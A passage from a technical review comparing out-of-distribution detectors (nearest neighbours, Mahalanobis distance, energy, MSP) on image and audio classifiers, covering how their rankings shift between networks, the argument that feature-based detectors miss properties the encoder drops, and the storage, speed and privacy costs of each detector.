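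The same detector can give very different results on two networks of the same design. On Sun and colleagues' ViT-B/16, FPR95 for iNaturalist was 7.30% with nearest neighbours and 17.56% with the Mahalanobis distance. On Kim and Yoon's ViT-B, the figures were 58.95% and 18.56%. The Mahalanobis results nearly agree, but the nearest-neighbour results differ by more than 50 percentage points. The cause is unclear, because the two studies probably used differently trained weights and may also have used different reference sets and test images. A good result on one ViT is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector for another.

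Some detectors are even more sensitive to the choice of network. SCALE, which enlarges a network's features by an input-dependent factor before computing the energy, had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50 in Kim and Yoon's main comparison, 38.34%, but its FPR95 on Swin-B was 87.56%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a pattern in such reversals. They tested 22 scores, though not plain nearest neighbours, on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned transformers. On the convolutional networks, energy and the highest logit worked best for near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training data. On the transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an embedding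 lies outside the main directions of the training data. Mahalanobis++ rarely reached the top group on these smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it ranked first more often than any other detector.

They also cite a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe. No detector in that comparison was best for every recipe.

If the ranking of detectors depends on the geometry of the features, measuring that geometry might show which detector to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's training embeddings gather around their mean, how evenly the means are spaced, and how well the means line up with the classifier's weights. They used these measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for each network. When they fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another, the shortlist's best detector came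 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest fixed detector did. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

These results are all on images. On audio, MSP beat both kinds of distance in the test of neural codecs and in Hofmann and colleagues' test of machine types. Both tests apparently used the Mahalanobis distance without scaling, so they don't show how well Mahalanobis++ would work on sound. MSP, energy and both kinds of distance all use the same pass through the network, so somebody with a sound classifier can easily try them on held-out classes before choosing.

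### Do distances answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that choosing a better score cannot solve the underlying problem. For detectors that use the features of a classifier, the argument has four premises:

1. Training a classifier rewards features that separate the known classes.
2. The property that makes an input unfamiliar may be of no use for separating those classes, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent it.
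3. If the encoder does not represent that property, unfamiliar inputs can get the same embeddings as familiar ones.
4. A detector that receives only the embeddings cannot tell such inputs apart.

They conclude that a distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

A classifier that only has to tell coughs from laughter could nearly succeed by counting bursts of sound, since a cough usually has one or two and laughter has many. If the encoder learned only this count, a slammed door, which makes a single burst, would be embedded among the coughs, and its k-NN distance would be as small as a real cough's. Changing $k$, adding training clips or switching to Mahalanobis++ could not help, because the slam and a single-burst cough would have identical embeddings and therefore identical scores. Energy and MSP would fail too, since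 the classifier computes its logits from the same embedding.

The fourth premise is a matter of logic, and the first describes how training works. The other two depend on what real encoders retain. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. The network reached 95% accuracy on those three classes, but when they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

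Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks have the same problem by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with unfamiliar examples to learn from, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not cleanly separate ImageNet from a difficult near-OOD collection. They treat its remaining error as the lowest possible for any method based on features, but this limit applies only to methods with a straight boundary. Nearest neighbours can separate a cluster of unfamiliar sounds that lies on a line between two familiar clusters, which a linear classifier cannot do. How often this would matter is unknown, because the paper's feature experiments used the Mahalanobis distance and related scores, not nearest neighbours.

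Encoders can also retain information that has nothing to do with whether an input is familiar, and an ordinary distance counts every direction in the feature space, including the irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to pick the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance. Irrelevant directions may explain why confidence beat distance in the tests on synthetic speech, even though the logits contain no information that the embedding lacks.

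Even with perfect features, a k-NN distance can misjudge an input, because it estimates only how common the input is among familiar data, and whether the input is OOD also depends on how common it is among unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, where familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar values a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. At −2 the familiar density is only 0.054, so a distance-based detector may well flag that value, although it is about 400 times more probable under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one. The detector is more likely to accept a value of 1, where the familiar density is 0.242, although that value is equally probable under both distributions. A detector that used both distributions would flag only large positive values. In practice the unfamiliar distribution is unknown, which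 is why Sun and colleagues had to assume in their theorem that it is spread evenly outside the familiar region.

### What can be said in reply

The best reply is that the encoder need not come from a classifier of the known classes. A self-supervised encoder such as BEATs, trained on a broad collection of sounds, should represent the difference between a slammed door and a cough, so the first premise doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training generally helps, but found that it does not remove the problem. Even when they trained the linear classifier on features from the largest image model they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data, its error on the difficult collection was over 5%.

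Broad pre-training also makes distances more sensitive to irrelevant variation. An encoder that represents the door slam will probably also represent the room, the microphone and the speaker, and a plain distance includes differences in all of them. This works fairly well for anomalous sound detection, because all the normal recordings come from one machine, but less well for source tracing. There, the raw embeddings from TADA's encoder did much worse than the same embeddings with a trained layer on top.

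A classifier may also retain the missing evidence in its earlier layers. De la Jara and colleagues tested this by following each image through the network. For every known class, they averaged the training images' features at each layer. They then trained a small extra network to predict an image's distance from its class average at the next layer, given its distance at the current one. They added up the prediction errors over the layers to get a score, and a high score means that the image's distances changed in an unusual way between layers. Adding this score to nearest neighbours lowered the average FPR95 from 29.2% to 18.5% on far-OOD images and from 51.9% to 46.6% on near-OOD images. With the same addition, Mahalanobis++ reached 19.2% on far-OOD images, slightly worse than nearest neighbours. The method uses no unfamiliar examples and adds about a third of a millisecond per image.

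The smaller gain on near-OOD images is consistent with the objection. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that the network processes an image resembling a known class in much the same way as images of that class, so there is less unusual behaviour to detect. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) also found that earlier layers help mainly with far-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, adding features from the last three convolutional layers raised the AUROC on far-OOD images from 83.48% to 90.01%, but lowered it on near-OOD images from 79.62% to 77.05%.

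A more direct remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. A class of "other sounds" would probably have the same limitation. A cough counter trained this way could learn to reject the sounds of doors and keyboards but not a barking dog.

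The objection therefore shows that good results on far-OOD sounds are weak evidence about near-OOD ones, not that nearest neighbours fail in general. If the cough counter reliably flags music and traffic, its encoder represents whatever sets those apart from a cough. A separate test is needed to find out whether it also represents what distinguishes a cough from the word "stop".

### Practical costs

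Energy and MSP need no stored data beyond the classifier. A nearest-neighbour detector stores about 64 megabytes of embeddings for the 15,570 training clips in Vocalsound. The Mahalanobis distance needs only six class means and one 1,024 by 1,024 covariance matrix, about 4 megabytes in total, and this size does not grow with the number of clips.

Yahiaoui and colleagues propose something in between. They split each class into clusters and store each cluster as a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each feature. A new input's score is the number of its features that fall outside the best-fitting box. With their rule for the number of clusters, the vocal sounds would need about 300 boxes, or 2.5 megabytes if the boxes used only the final embeddings.

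The Gaussian method's advantage in storage disappears for small reference sets. A thousand recordings of a machine, at 1,024 numbers each, also take about 4 megabytes. With fewer recordings than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse, because the data do not vary in some directions. Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to each number on the matrix's diagonal to prevent such problems. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) instead discards the directions with the least variance, which the inverse would otherwise magnify. If familiar embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, a deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance. Discarding these directions improved on the full Mahalanobis distance and on the plain distance to the class means in 22 of 24 comparisons on images, but the study did not test nearest neighbours.

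Speed depends heavily on the implementation. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance took Sun and colleagues 35.83 milliseconds per image, about three and a half times as long as nearest neighbours with the full reference set and five times as long as energy. The Gaussian method need not be this slow. Its squared distance expands to

$$z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - 2z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

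The first term is the same for every class, and the detector can compute $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and the last term in advance, as Kim and Yoon do. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, this takes about 6 million multiplications per image, compared with 4 billion for computing each class separately and nearly 3 billion for an exact nearest-neighbour search.

To update a nearest-neighbour detector, the operator only has to add or delete embeddings and, if the collection is large, update the search index. For the Gaussian method, the operator has to recompute the means and covariance, which takes one pass over the data, or less with running totals. Energy and MSP can change only if the classifier does. Retraining the encoder makes all the stored embeddings, means and covariances useless, and the operator needs the original recordings to rebuild them. Any of these changes also requires a new threshold.

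Detectors that store less are better for privacy. A reference set contains a separate embedding for every recording, and speech embeddings can carry information about the speaker's voice. The mean embedding of 2,600 coughs reveals far less about any one person, though the mean of three might not. But if someone withdraws consent, the operator can delete that person's embeddings from a reference set immediately, while removing them from a mean and a covariance matrix requires the embeddings or the recordings again. Neither step removes what the encoder learned from those recordings.
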